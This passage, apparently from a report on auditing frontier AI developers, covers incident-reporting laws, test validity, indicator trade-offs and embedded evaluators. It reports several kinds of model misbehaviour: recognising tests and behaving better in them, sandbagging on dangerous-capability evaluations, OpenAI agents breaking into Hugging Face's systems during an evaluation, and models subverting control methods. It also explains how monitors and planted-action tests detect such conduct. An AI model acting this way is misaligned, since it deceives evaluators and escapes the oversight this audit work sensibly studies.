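| California SB 53 | Harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury from compromised weights or loss of control; certain cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risks, an appropriate authority |
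| New York RAISE Act | Safety incidents, in categories broadly similar to California's | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | State government |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights duties; under the code, serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay" under the Act; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the type | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

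Whether the theft of a model's weights counts as an incident depends on the definition used. The EU code gives the developer five days to report it, even if nobody has used the stolen model, while California's SB 53 counts a theft only if it results in death or injury. If a model broke into another company's systems and nobody was hurt, that might also fall outside SB 53's definition, unless the model had deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

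A developer that takes three months to discover a break-in and then reports it promptly has met these deadlines, because none of them starts when the incident happens. A developer can therefore have a clean compliance record and still be very poor at detecting incidents. California will publish only anonymised summaries, so an external auditor needs to get the reports from the developer.

Most near misses fall outside these duties, and public databases don't fill the gap. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) noted that the AI Incident Database had more than 2,000 reports but covered only tangible harms from deployed systems. The paper proposed that developers report near misses as well as harms to governments, independent experts and each other. Only developers that contributed information would receive it, which would discourage companies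 from learning about their competitors' failures while hiding their own. Until such a system exists, an auditor will find most near misses only in the company's internal records.

### When a test result measures safety

Tests are an attractive substitute for scarce incidents because they can produce thousands of results in a day. But a test result is evidence of safety only if it is related to harm in actual use. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) suggests asking first whether a claim is about a criterion or a construct. "The model refused 490 of these 500 requests" is about a criterion, which testers can measure directly, while "The model is safe" is about a construct, an abstract quality that they can only infer from such measurements. A test has construct validity if it measures the quality it is supposed to measure, and external validity if its results hold in real use.

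Many published tests are weak proxies for harm. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 79 per cent of the benchmarks it examined reduced safety to a binary pass or fail, ignoring severity. On such a benchmark, a model that gives mildly rude answers to 2 per cent of requests would look worse than one that responds to 1 per cent with usable instructions for a weapon. The paper also points out that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm.

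Even a good test result is uncertain. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department (ISED), gives the example of a model that succeeds on 83 of 100 questions. Its true success rate on similar questions could plausibly be from 74 to 89 per cent, so another model that scores 87 may be no better.

The uncertainty matters for the pass mark proposed earlier for Developer N, which allows at most 5 of 500 attempts to get help with biological weapons to succeed. If exactly 5 succeed, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 0.3 to 2.3 per cent. An attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, 100 attempts give a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. An auditor concerned with harm should therefore ask how many attempts an attacker could make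 before the developer noticed, and what a success would let the attacker do.

Anthropic raised similar concerns in advice on safety evaluations that it published on 13 November 2026. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that the company wants tests to measure whether a model's responses make harm more or less likely. Refusal rates often don't measure this. A model that refuses to discuss suicide at all would score well on a refusal test while failing users in crisis. Anthropic therefore recommends measuring both compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones.

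The advice also covers long conversations, because a model that refuses a first request may comply by the fifth message. Business Standard describes a test in which a second AI model plays a user who presents a romance scam as help for a widowed relative who wants a financially secure partner. The second model adapts to each answer, and the tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate response at any point. An AI grader may mark a harmful answer as safe because it contains a warning, so Anthropic also wants developers to check AI graders against human experts.

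The advice is sensible, though Anthropic has an interest in how people judge its models. Following it would mostly improve construct validity. External validity is harder to achieve because the model may be able to tell a test from real use.

### Models that recognise tests

In September 2026, Kumari reported in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic had found its models sometimes recognised when they were being evaluated and changed their behaviour. In its risk report, the company said they might do this more consistently than researchers believed. It also said its methods of measuring such recognition were imperfect. A model might also "sandbag", or deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous capabilities, perhaps to improve its chances of deployment.

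If a model recognises some tests and behaves better in them, its test results understate how often it misbehaves, just as an incident log understates incidents when detection is poor. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of the situations it does not recognise as tests, and never in those it does. If it recognises 80 per cent of the tests, testers will see it misbehave in only 1 per cent of them. They could correct for this if they knew what share of the tests the model recognised, but they can't measure that share well. If they believed it was 50 per cent, they would estimate the true rate of misbehaviour at 2 per cent instead of 5.

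When a model can recognise that it is being tested, reassuring results lose more of their value as evidence than worrying ones. A model that builds a working cyberattack in a test has shown that it can build one, whether or not it recognised the test. A model that fails to build one may lack the ability, may be hiding it, or may have had too little help from the testers. Similarly, good behaviour in a recognisable test is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

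Anthropic has tried to make its tests more realistic by basing scenarios on transcripts of real internal work. Kumari writes that the company also intends to keep arguments for safety that do not depend on realistic tests, such as those based on monitoring after deployment. An auditor can compare test results with monitoring data. If a model almost never takes unauthorised actions in tests but monitoring regularly detects them in use, the auditor should distrust the tests. If both rates are low, the evidence for safety is stronger, though a model that recognises tests may also recognise which sessions are monitored.

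Test scores can also hide incidents that happen during testing. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face while looking for the solutions to a cybersecurity evaluation. Kumari notes that OpenAI did not conclude that the models had recognised the test. Even so, an auditor who saw only their scores could have recorded a strong performance and missed the break-in. Auditors should therefore ask for a record of what went wrong during testing along with the results.

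### Whether outcomes measure governance at all

Even if Developer N could count every incident perfectly, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama would doubt that the count measured its governance. *What Is Governance?* (Fukuyama, 2013), which is about governments, defines governance as the ability to make and enforce rules and to deliver services. Fukuyama rejects measuring it by results such as literacy or health.

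His main objection is that results have other causes. The Coleman Report, an American study from the 1960s, found that pupils' results depended much more on their families and friends than on what schools received from the government. He adds that the quality of public services is hard to measure, and that bad methods can produce good results, as when a police state reduces crime by torturing suspects.

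All three objections apply to AI developers. The harm from Developer N's models depends partly on how many criminals choose them and how well the victims protect themselves. The company could also achieve a good result by a bad method, such as refusing every question about biology, even from doctors. Fukuyama would instead measure the autonomy of a government's bureaucracy and the government's capacity, including its resources and the professionalism of its officials. The closest equivalents at a developer are the resources and authority of its safety staff.

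Robert Rotberg and Craig Boardman instead suggest judging a government by what it achieves, according to Holt and Manning's *Fukuyama Is Right about Measuring State Quality* (2014). Fukuyama concedes that good procedures may not lead to good results. That is a reason not to rely on inputs alone, and so is the weak predictive power of corporate governance ratings. Fukuyama's critics also complained that he ignored governance by private actors, as Washington Monthly's *Fukuyama on measuring governance* (2013) reports, so applying his argument to a company extends it.

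The World Bank's *How can we measure state capacity?* agrees with Fukuyama that it is hard to tell what causes policy outcomes, but still favours measuring central agencies by outcomes that are "the product of their own capacity", such as whether public spending stays within agreed limits. For an AI developer, the nearest equivalent is how often its safeguards fail under attack.

Suppose all of Developer N's serious incidents came from attacks by outsiders. Two years ago outsiders made 200 serious attempts, of which 8 succeeded. Last year they made 100, of which 4 succeeded. Incidents halved because there were fewer attempts, but the safeguards still failed 4 per cent of the time. An auditor can check this failure rate against a test in which hired attackers make a known number of attempts. The check is necessary because the company may not notice every attempt, and the attacks it misses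 are more likely to be the ones that succeeded.

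## Weighing verifiability against relevance

An auditor choosing indicators has to decide how much verifiability to give up for relevance, or the reverse. Verifiability is the degree to which independent checkers with the same evidence would reach the same value. Relevance is the degree to which a change in an indicator reflects a change in actual safety. For example, two auditors could agree within a day on how many safety staff Developer N employs. The rate at which its safeguards fail under attack is more relevant, and an insurer would rather know it, but the auditors might never agree on it.

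### The trade-off in accounting

The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which sets accounting standards for American companies, faced the same problem. Its 1980 concepts statement, *Qualitative Characteristics of Accounting Information*, named relevance and reliability as the two primary qualities of useful information. Relevant information can make a difference to a decision by helping someone predict an outcome or by confirming or correcting their expectations. Reliable information represents what it claims to represent, and users have some assurance that it does.

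FASB used the example of a drug to explain the difference between reliability and relevance. People might call a drug reliable because it cures the disease, or because the bottle contains what the label lists. FASB called the first quality relevance and only the second reliability. Developer N's staff count could be reliable in this sense without being relevant.

FASB treated verifiability as one component of reliability and proposed to measure it by how closely independent measurements cluster. Accountants' measurements of a company's cash would be nearly identical. They would disagree more about how much of what customers owe will be paid, and most about the value of ageing machinery. But agreement doesn't show that a measurement is right. Some companies without fire insurance used to record part of their expected future losses as an expense every year. An auditor could easily verify the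 method, but in a year with no fires the accounts showed a loss that had not happened.

FASB wanted information to have at least a minimum of both relevance and reliability. Above that minimum, how much reliability to give up for relevance would depend on the circumstances. It warned that if reliability always came first, audited accounts would come to contain "highly reliable but largely irrelevant" information while the useful facts appeared elsewhere.

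In 2010 FASB and its international counterpart, the International Accounting Standards Board, replaced reliability with "faithful representation", which requires information to be complete, neutral and free from error. They moved verifiability to a second tier of "enhancing" qualities, along with comparability, timeliness and understandability. FASB's *Conceptual Framework for Financial Reporting* (2018), an amended edition of the 2010 text, gives two reasons. First, people disagreed about what "reliability" meant, and many took it to mean verifiability or precision. Research summarised by the International Federation of Accountants does trace the term to older ideas of verifiability and objectivity. Second, strictly requiring verifiability could exclude forward-looking estimates that investors need but nobody can check directly, such as expected cash flows.

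In the revision, FASB also recommends starting with something users need to know about, then finding the most relevant type of information on it, and then checking whether that information is available and can represent the thing faithfully. If not, the preparer moves to the next most relevant type. An auditor who starts with whatever is easiest to verify will come to the payroll records first, and may stop before considering more relevant evidence.

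Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Getting a better framework* sets out the view that the change lost something important, because auditors examine financial statements and the information in them must therefore be verifiable to some degree. On this view, the new definition of verifiability is also too weak, because it requires consensus among observers but not reasonable certainty about the amount. IASB staff acknowledged in 2017 that the 2010 text still implied a trade-off, and the IASB made it explicit the next year. Under the wording in HKICPA's *Conceptual Framework for Financial Reporting* (2022), the Hong Kong edition, a highly uncertain estimate may still be the most useful one if it is the most relevant and the company explains the uncertainty. In other cases, a slightly less relevant but more certain estimate is better.

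This criticism applies more strongly to an external auditor than to a company preparing its accounts. The company can publish an uncertain estimate with an explanation, but an auditor can't honestly give assurance about something nobody can check. An auditor of AI safety should therefore start from relevance, as in the 2010 search order, but keep the 1980 requirement for a minimum of each quality.

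### A model of the trade-off

Economists have a mathematical model of this problem, which Budde traces to Feltham and Xie (1994). An employee divides effort among several tasks, and the employer pays according to an imperfect measure of the result. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes such measures with two parameters. Distortion is how far the measure rewards the wrong tasks, and risk is how much it varies for reasons outside the employee's control.

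In an audit, the insurer can take the employer's place and Developer N the employee's. Suppose the insurer gives Developer N a discount that depends on one indicator. The company chooses an effort vector **a** = (*a*₁, *a*₂), where *a*₁ is real safety work and *a*₂ is paperwork. (These might also be two dimensions of one job, a possibility that Holmström and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) allowed for.) The model has four parts:

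- Safety is worth **f**·**a**, which means *f*₁*a*₁ + *f*₂*a*₂.
- The indicator equals **g**·**a** plus random noise with an average of zero and a variance of σ².
- Effort costs the company ½|**a**|², or ½(*a*₁² + *a*₂²), so each extra unit costs more than the last.
- The discount rises by *b* for each point on the indicator. A company with risk aversion *r* treats the resulting uncertainty as a cost of ½*rb*²σ².

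The company expects to gain *b*(**g**·**a**) from its effort and pays ½|**a**|² for it. It does best by choosing **a** = *b***g**, so it divides its effort according to what raises the indicator, whatever that does for safety. The discount itself only moves money from the insurer to the company, so the total value to both is the safety produced minus the costs of effort and risk:

*V* = *b*(**f**·**g**) − ½*b*²|**g**|² − ½*b*²*r*σ²

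Setting the derivative with respect to *b* to zero gives the best weight for the indicator, and substituting that weight back gives the value it achieves:

*b* = **f**·**g** ÷ (|**g**|² + *r*σ²)

*V* = ½(**f**·**g**)² ÷ (|**g**|² + *r*σ²)

Now suppose paperwork does nothing for safety, so **f** = (1, 0). The insurer can use the number of complete gate files, which is precise but mostly reflects paperwork, or the results of an attack test, which are noisy but mostly reflect safety work.

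| | Complete gate files | Attack test |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of each task on the indicator, **g** | (0.3, 0.95) | (0.95, 0.3) |
| Noise times risk aversion, *r*σ² | 0.05 | 2 |
| Best weight, *b* | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Resulting effort on safety work and paperwork | 0.09 and 0.27 | 0.30 and 0.10 |
| Value, *V* | 0.04 | 0.15 |

The attack test is worth about three and a half times as much as the file count, even though its noise term is 40 times larger. It remains better until its *r*σ² reaches about 9.5. Making the file count more precise would barely help, because its value would be only 0.045 even with no noise. If the insurer could observe safety work directly and pay for it, the value would be 0.5.

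In this model, an indicator can be both verifiable and noisy. Everyone might agree that Developer N logged four serious incidents last year, which makes the count verifiable, but it is also noisy because luck affects it. More checking can reduce disagreement between auditors but can't remove the effect of luck on the count.

The model also assumes that the insurer knows **f** and **g**. In practice, an auditor has to guess how much each kind of work raises an indicator, and a confident mistake can do harm. Suppose the insurer gives the attack test a weight of 0.32, but the test's true **g** is (0.3, 0.95) because the company can do well on it by documenting its defences instead of improving them. The value is then about −0.06, which is worse than offering no discount. This is a good reason to reward an indicator only weakly until there is evidence that it is relevant.

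The model also assumes that the data are honest. If Developer N can alter its records, doing so becomes a third task that raises the indicator without affecting safety. If a unit of effort spent altering records raises the attack-test indicator by 2, the value falls from 0.15 to about 0.06, even after the insurer adjusts the weight. The model covers only one period. Over several years the noise would partly average out, but the company would also learn to raise the score without improving safety, an example of Goodhart's law (a measure tends to stop working once it becomes a target).

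If risk matters as the model assumes, employers should offer less incentive pay where results are more uncertain, but Prendergast's *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (2002) questions whether the data show this. A large developer may not mind the uncertainty much, so *r* may be small, which would strengthen the case for the noisy but relevant indicator. But noise can also mislead whoever reads the audit, even if the company doesn't mind risk at all.

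### Choosing among six indicators for Developer N

An auditor can roughly rate each candidate indicator, even though nobody can calculate **f** and **g** for a real developer. The ratings below are illustrative, for an insurer worried about harm from Developer N's models. Relevance is low if the developer could change the indicator a lot without becoming more or less safe. Verifiability is low if two auditors with the same evidence would often reach materially different answers.

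| Candidate indicator | Relevance | Verifiability | Cost | Ease of manipulation | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff ÷ all employees | Low | High | Low | High; the company can relabel staff | Discard |
| Whether anyone can stop a release against the chief executive's wishes | Medium | High | Low | Medium; the company can appoint someone who never refuses | Keep |
| Exception rate at safety gates, with a sample drawn from server logs | Medium | High | Medium | Medium; staff can backdate approvals | Keep |
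| Share of the auditor's planted unauthorised actions that the monitor flags | High | Medium | High | Low, if the company can't recognise them | Keep |
| Serious incidents per million agent-hours | High | Medium, if a second source confirms the count | Medium | High; managers can narrow the meaning of "serious" | Keep, alongside the planted actions |
| Probability that managers would delay a profitable launch if safety staff objected | High | Low | Medium | High; managers know what answer to give | Discard as a number |

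The auditor first discards anything with a low rating for relevance or verifiability. Adding up the four ratings would be a mistake, because the staff count might then be kept just because it is cheap and easy to confirm. FASB's two frameworks differ in many ways, but both rule this out because verifying an irrelevant fact doesn't make it useful.

The relevance ratings depend on the reader, so a government worried about stolen weights would probably consider the exception rate less relevant. Deeper access to the company can make a relevant fact verifiable, so the verifiability ratings depend on what the auditor can see.

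A numerical indicator is not necessarily verifiable. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined published test results for 5,816 AI models on 635 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. For 98.2 per cent of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5 per cent in 51.9 per cent of cases. The models that several organisations choose to test may not be typical, and some of the differences probably reflect different test settings. But readers often can't tell whether they do, because 96.5 per cent of the reported measures lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. The "medium" rating for the planted-action test in the table therefore applies only if the auditor records those details.

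From the remaining indicators, the auditor should keep ones with different weaknesses. The exception rate covers releases but doesn't measure whether the procedures are any good. The planted actions test whether one important control works but give little information about releases. If the insurer could afford only one of the more expensive indicators, the planted actions would probably be the better choice because they are more relevant and harder to manipulate. The question about who can stop a release costs little enough to include either way.

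The insurer's discount shows how much a second indicator adds. On its own, the attack test was worth 0.15. Adding the precise count of gate files raises this only to about 0.16, if the insurer chooses the best weight for each. Adding a second test that is just as relevant and just as noisy raises it to about 0.23, provided the errors in the two tests are independent. A second attack test by the same team, using the same methods, would add much less. A better pair would be a test by hired attackers and a count of incidents that engineers discovered themselves.

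The auditor should choose the cheaper of two otherwise similar indicators, but a high cost isn't a reason to return to the staff count. If Developer N refuses to pay for planted actions, the auditor can follow FASB's order and look for the next most relevant evidence, such as the share of real incidents that the monitor caught first. The auditor should then disclose the substitution in the report and explain the reason for it.

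### When expert judgement is better than a number

The insurer may still want to know whether Developer N's managers would delay a profitable launch. An auditor could describe the last two times safety staff objected to a launch, including who decided, what the delay cost and what changed as a result. This would be more useful than asking staff to estimate the probability and publishing the average, because readers would take a figure such as 70 per cent to reflect far more knowledge than anyone has. From these cases, the auditor might conclude that managers had accepted delays of a few days but had never faced one that would lose them a major customer.

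Judgement like this is better than a number when there are few cases, they differ in important ways, and nobody could have written a sensible scoring rule in advance. METR made such a judgement when it found that Anthropic's risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and an exception rate could not have replaced it. Brundage and colleagues likewise think that experts are needed to interpret many confidential details of a developer's safety work. They want auditors to be able to choose their own metrics and criteria instead of only checking those the company selected, and they worry that auditing could become "a checkbox exercise". Numbers are better when there are many similar cases. For example, calculating what share of a million sessions the monitor covered doesn't require an expert's opinion.

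Financial accounting leaves room for judgement too. An error in a company's accounts is "material" if it would probably have influenced a reasonable reader. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) refuses to set a general standard for this. A fixed rule would replace a judgement about the specific case with a collective judgement about cases in general, which FASB sees no reason to think is always better. But FASB leaves this judgement to people who understand the company's circumstances, by which it means those who prepare the accounts. An AI developer that decided which of its own incidents were important would have a conflict of interest. FASB's argument therefore supports judgement by an external auditor only if the auditor knows the company well enough.

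A serious objection to relying on judgements is that they are harder to contest than counts. If an auditor reports three exceptions in 52 gate decisions, Developer N can open the three files and show that one is a clerical error. If the auditor reports that managers are "unlikely to resist commercial pressure", Developer N cannot refute it with any single file. A lenient auditor can also soften a vague sentence more easily than change a count. When two developers receive different verdicts from different auditors, neither can be sure that the auditors applied the same standard.

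Publishing the reasons partly answers this objection. The auditor should state the evidence, assumptions, degree of confidence and what would change the conclusion. FASB asks companies for similar disclosures when they publish forecasts that nobody can yet verify. Brundage and colleagues also propose giving companies a structured way to correct factual errors without putting undue pressure on the conclusions. Developer N could then show, for example, that a launch was delayed by three weeks rather than three days, and the auditor would have to explain why the verdict should still stand.

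Auditors can also measure how often their judgements agree. Suppose two auditors separately read the same 50 gate decisions and judge whether the approver gave adequate reasons. Each marks 40 as adequate, and they agree on 42 of the 50, or 84 per cent. But if each had marked 80 per cent as adequate at random, they would still have agreed about 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here it is (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.5, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

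A kappa of 0.5 suggests that the auditors need a clearer definition of "adequate". Kappa can be much higher. When two reviewers working with Reuel and colleagues categorized 730 recommendations from research papers, it was between 0.865 and 0.895 for the categories that allowed only one label. But sorting recommendations is easier than judging managers, and two auditors with the same training may agree because they make the same mistake. If they disagree, they can report both views, which gives the reader a fairer picture than an average.

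These methods don't remove the objection entirely. Publishing some reasons would reveal security weaknesses, so the public may see only a redacted version, which outsiders can't properly challenge. Numbers also depend on judgement, since somebody decides what counts as a "serious" incident, but a written definition can apply equally to every company. Automatic penalties should therefore depend on indicators that the company can recalculate. The insurer could raise Developer N's premium whenever the monitor misses more than 10 per cent of planted actions, and use the auditor's doubts about the managers to decide how closely to examine the company before renewing its policy.

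## Designing the audit: access, independence, timing and publication

An auditor can measure how often Developer N's monitor misses planted actions only if the company lets somebody plant them. Developer N could also withhold its server logs, choose which employees the auditor meets, or insist on approving the report before the insurer sees it. An auditor should therefore negotiate access, payment and publication before finalizing the indicators.

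### Which indicators each kind of access allows

| Access | Indicators for Developer N that become usable | What the auditor still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Whether a safety framework exists, what it promises and how its wording has changed | Whether anyone follows it |
| Internal records that the company hands over | Who can stop a release; exception rate in the files supplied | Whether the company left out the worst files |
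| Private interviews | What happened the last time somebody objected to a launch; whether staff fear retaliation | How often such things happen |
| Direct access to internal systems | Exception rate in a sample drawn from server logs; monitoring coverage; time to human review; dates of incidents | Whether the controls would stop a capable attacker |
| Permission to test live controls | Share of planted actions that the monitor flags; success rate of hired attackers | How managers would act under pressure they have not yet faced |

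These kinds of access work best together. Server logs might show that a model went live before its tests finished, and a private interview might reveal who allowed it and why.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for deeper kinds of access because outsiders can't tell from the finished model whether monitors cover every deployment or how staff respond to worrying behaviour. The argument is sound, although Apollo had an interest in the conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the developer with almost as much access as an employee.

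Who chooses the interviewees can matter more than how many there are. Suppose 10 of Developer N's 160 safety staff know that managers backdated an approval. An auditor who interviews 20 of the 160 at random has about a 75 per cent chance of meeting at least one of the 10, but that chance may be zero if managers choose the 20.

### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit need to know how much the auditor had to take on trust. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe this. The table's conclusions about Developer N are illustrative.

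| Level | How the auditor works | What the auditor could conclude about Developer N | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and mostly examines particular systems | The flagship model passed its tests, assuming the company supplied the right model and records | The most thorough existing practice; proposed baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's word and considers risks across the company | Staff followed the release rules for the models that the auditor found in the server logs | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
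| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted and examines the full range of systems, processes and risks | Staff followed the rules everywhere, including on systems the company had not pointed out | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out materially significant deception | The company is not hiding anything that would change the conclusion | Not yet feasible |

An audit's assurance level (AAL) indicates how much confidence readers can place in its findings, not how safe the company is. An AAL-2 audit may find that a developer is dangerous, and readers would have more reason to believe that finding than if it came from an AAL-1 audit.

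More access doesn't help if nobody knows how to measure what a company claims. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of verifying and auditing is premature. Companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Even an AAL-4 audit of a claim about this could establish only that the company was honest, not that it was right. Her objection has less force for governance, because an auditor doesn't need a theory of how models behave to find out whether somebody approved a release before the tests finished.

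Auditing practice has changed quickly since January. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated at OpenAI's offices. Mother Jones reports that they had six days on site over three visits. It also reports that they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. By October METR had a team working inside Anthropic, an arrangement that roughly fits AAL-2. OpenAI's November agreements give fairly deep access to models, but their scope is closer to AAL-1.

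### METR's team at Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The company therefore lets evaluators see the information and publish "evidence and reasoned conclusions" about risk.

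Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, citing TechCrunch. METR can publish findings on risks, incidents and practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may require narrowly defined redactions, and METR may question them publicly without revealing what they cover.

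Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators, and METR has the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and have publication rights similar to METR's.

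NDTV reports that METR still has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. UA.News instead says that Anthropic may ask METR to remove these categories from its reports. The difference matters because an evaluator can consider evidence that is redacted from its report, but not evidence it never saw. Excluding model architecture probably harms a governance audit the least. Without customer data, an auditor can't check whether reviewers handled a case of misuse correctly. Excluding privileged information could also hide an incident if lawyers led the only investigation of it, so an auditor should ask for a separate factual record of every serious incident.

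Six people may also be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic had compared the arrangement to the examiners that regulators station in large banks, but Krell says banks get whole teams of examiners, backed by decades of examined process.

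A team of six can audit release decisions fairly thoroughly, but not everything the models do. If each person works 1,700 hours a year, the team has about 10,000 hours in total. If each gate file takes three hours to read, they could read all 240 of Developer N's in 720 hours. They could not read a million monitored sessions, so they would have to rely on samples or on AI agents for those.

### OpenAI's four agreements

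On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study or test AI models. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said the agreements also support its commitments under the White House accord.

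Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the most detailed of the four agreements. A team of six will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the methods used to keep them, or their successors, aligned and under control. The table compares the terms of all four agreements, which thezvi collected, with METR's terms at Anthropic.

| Assessor | Scope | Staff interviews | Publication and redaction | Exclusions |
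|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and practices | Anthropic encourages staff to talk | No approval needed; narrow redactions, which METR can challenge | Customer data, privileged information, model architecture |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Subversion by models in training, tests and internal use | Pre-approved staff; OpenAI must know before a substantive talk with anyone else | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Whatever OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
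| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Unclear | After OpenAI redacts confidential information | Other training runs; a broader study of monitoring awaits agreement |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of alignment tests, over six weeks | Pre-approved researchers | After OpenAI redacts confidential information | Public results on models used only inside the company |
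| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Unclear | Publishes lessons as it goes; its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers | Unclear |

A further restriction is that Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from having one employee's careless remark published as fact, but it also lets the company block an accurate account of something nobody wrote down. However, Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to attest and explain how that limits its conclusions.

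Many safety researchers consider the terms a retreat from Altman's promise. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's Slack messages. OpenAI had also recently dismissed three safety employees. thezvi writes that the stated reason was sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety, which may discourage other employees from talking to assessors. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators of the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's statement an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to quietly abandon.

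OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It added that assessors can ask to talk to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, its frontier assurances lead, said the access was deep and covered the tools and models that matter most for assessing safety claims.

The critics are right that this is not employee-like access, since an employee can usually read internal messages and talk to colleagues without telling management first. (Mother Jones, which makes the same criticism, discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.) The lack of Slack access may be the most serious restriction for an auditor, because a chat may be the only record of a decision to skip a gate.

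The narrow scope limits a governance audit even more. thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR had wanted to analyse internal incidents, but the agreement covers one training run. The same month, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". An auditor would want to see how managers responded to each incident. Transluce hopes to return for about eight weeks in early 2027 and learn how test results inform release decisions, which would bring its work much closer to governance.

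### Redacted evidence

METR's two reports on Anthropic, published on 5 November, show the value and limits of deep access. The underlying assessment began before the embedded programme, and Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR worked with internal data and interviews for about 11 weeks, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and found that the company's public risk report "overall understates" the acceleration.

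The assessment also tested one of Anthropic's judgements about itself. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An outsider with only the public risk report could hardly have reached that conclusion.

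Outsiders can't properly check METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who serves as its responsible scaling officer, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions by saying that details of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster.

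That second reason is a real safety concern, but it applies most strongly to the evidence that would best explain the risk. A company could also cite it to remove evidence that is merely embarrassing. One remedy is to let a second evaluator who took no part in the first assessment read the full report and state publicly whether the redacted evidence supports the report's conclusions. Brundage and colleagues would also send unredacted reports to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators.

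### The Gujarat experiment

An auditor with full access may still report too favourably on a client who pays the fee. The best evidence comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan. The pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, required certain plants to submit yearly audits of their emissions. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

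The researchers and the regulator randomly selected about half of 473 plants to operate under new rules for two years. Each of these plants received a randomly assigned auditor, so it couldn't look for a lenient one. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, so the auditor didn't risk losing it by reporting an unwelcome reading. Independent technical staff also repeated a random sample of the auditors' readings, a procedure called back-checking. In the second year, auditors with more accurate readings earned more.

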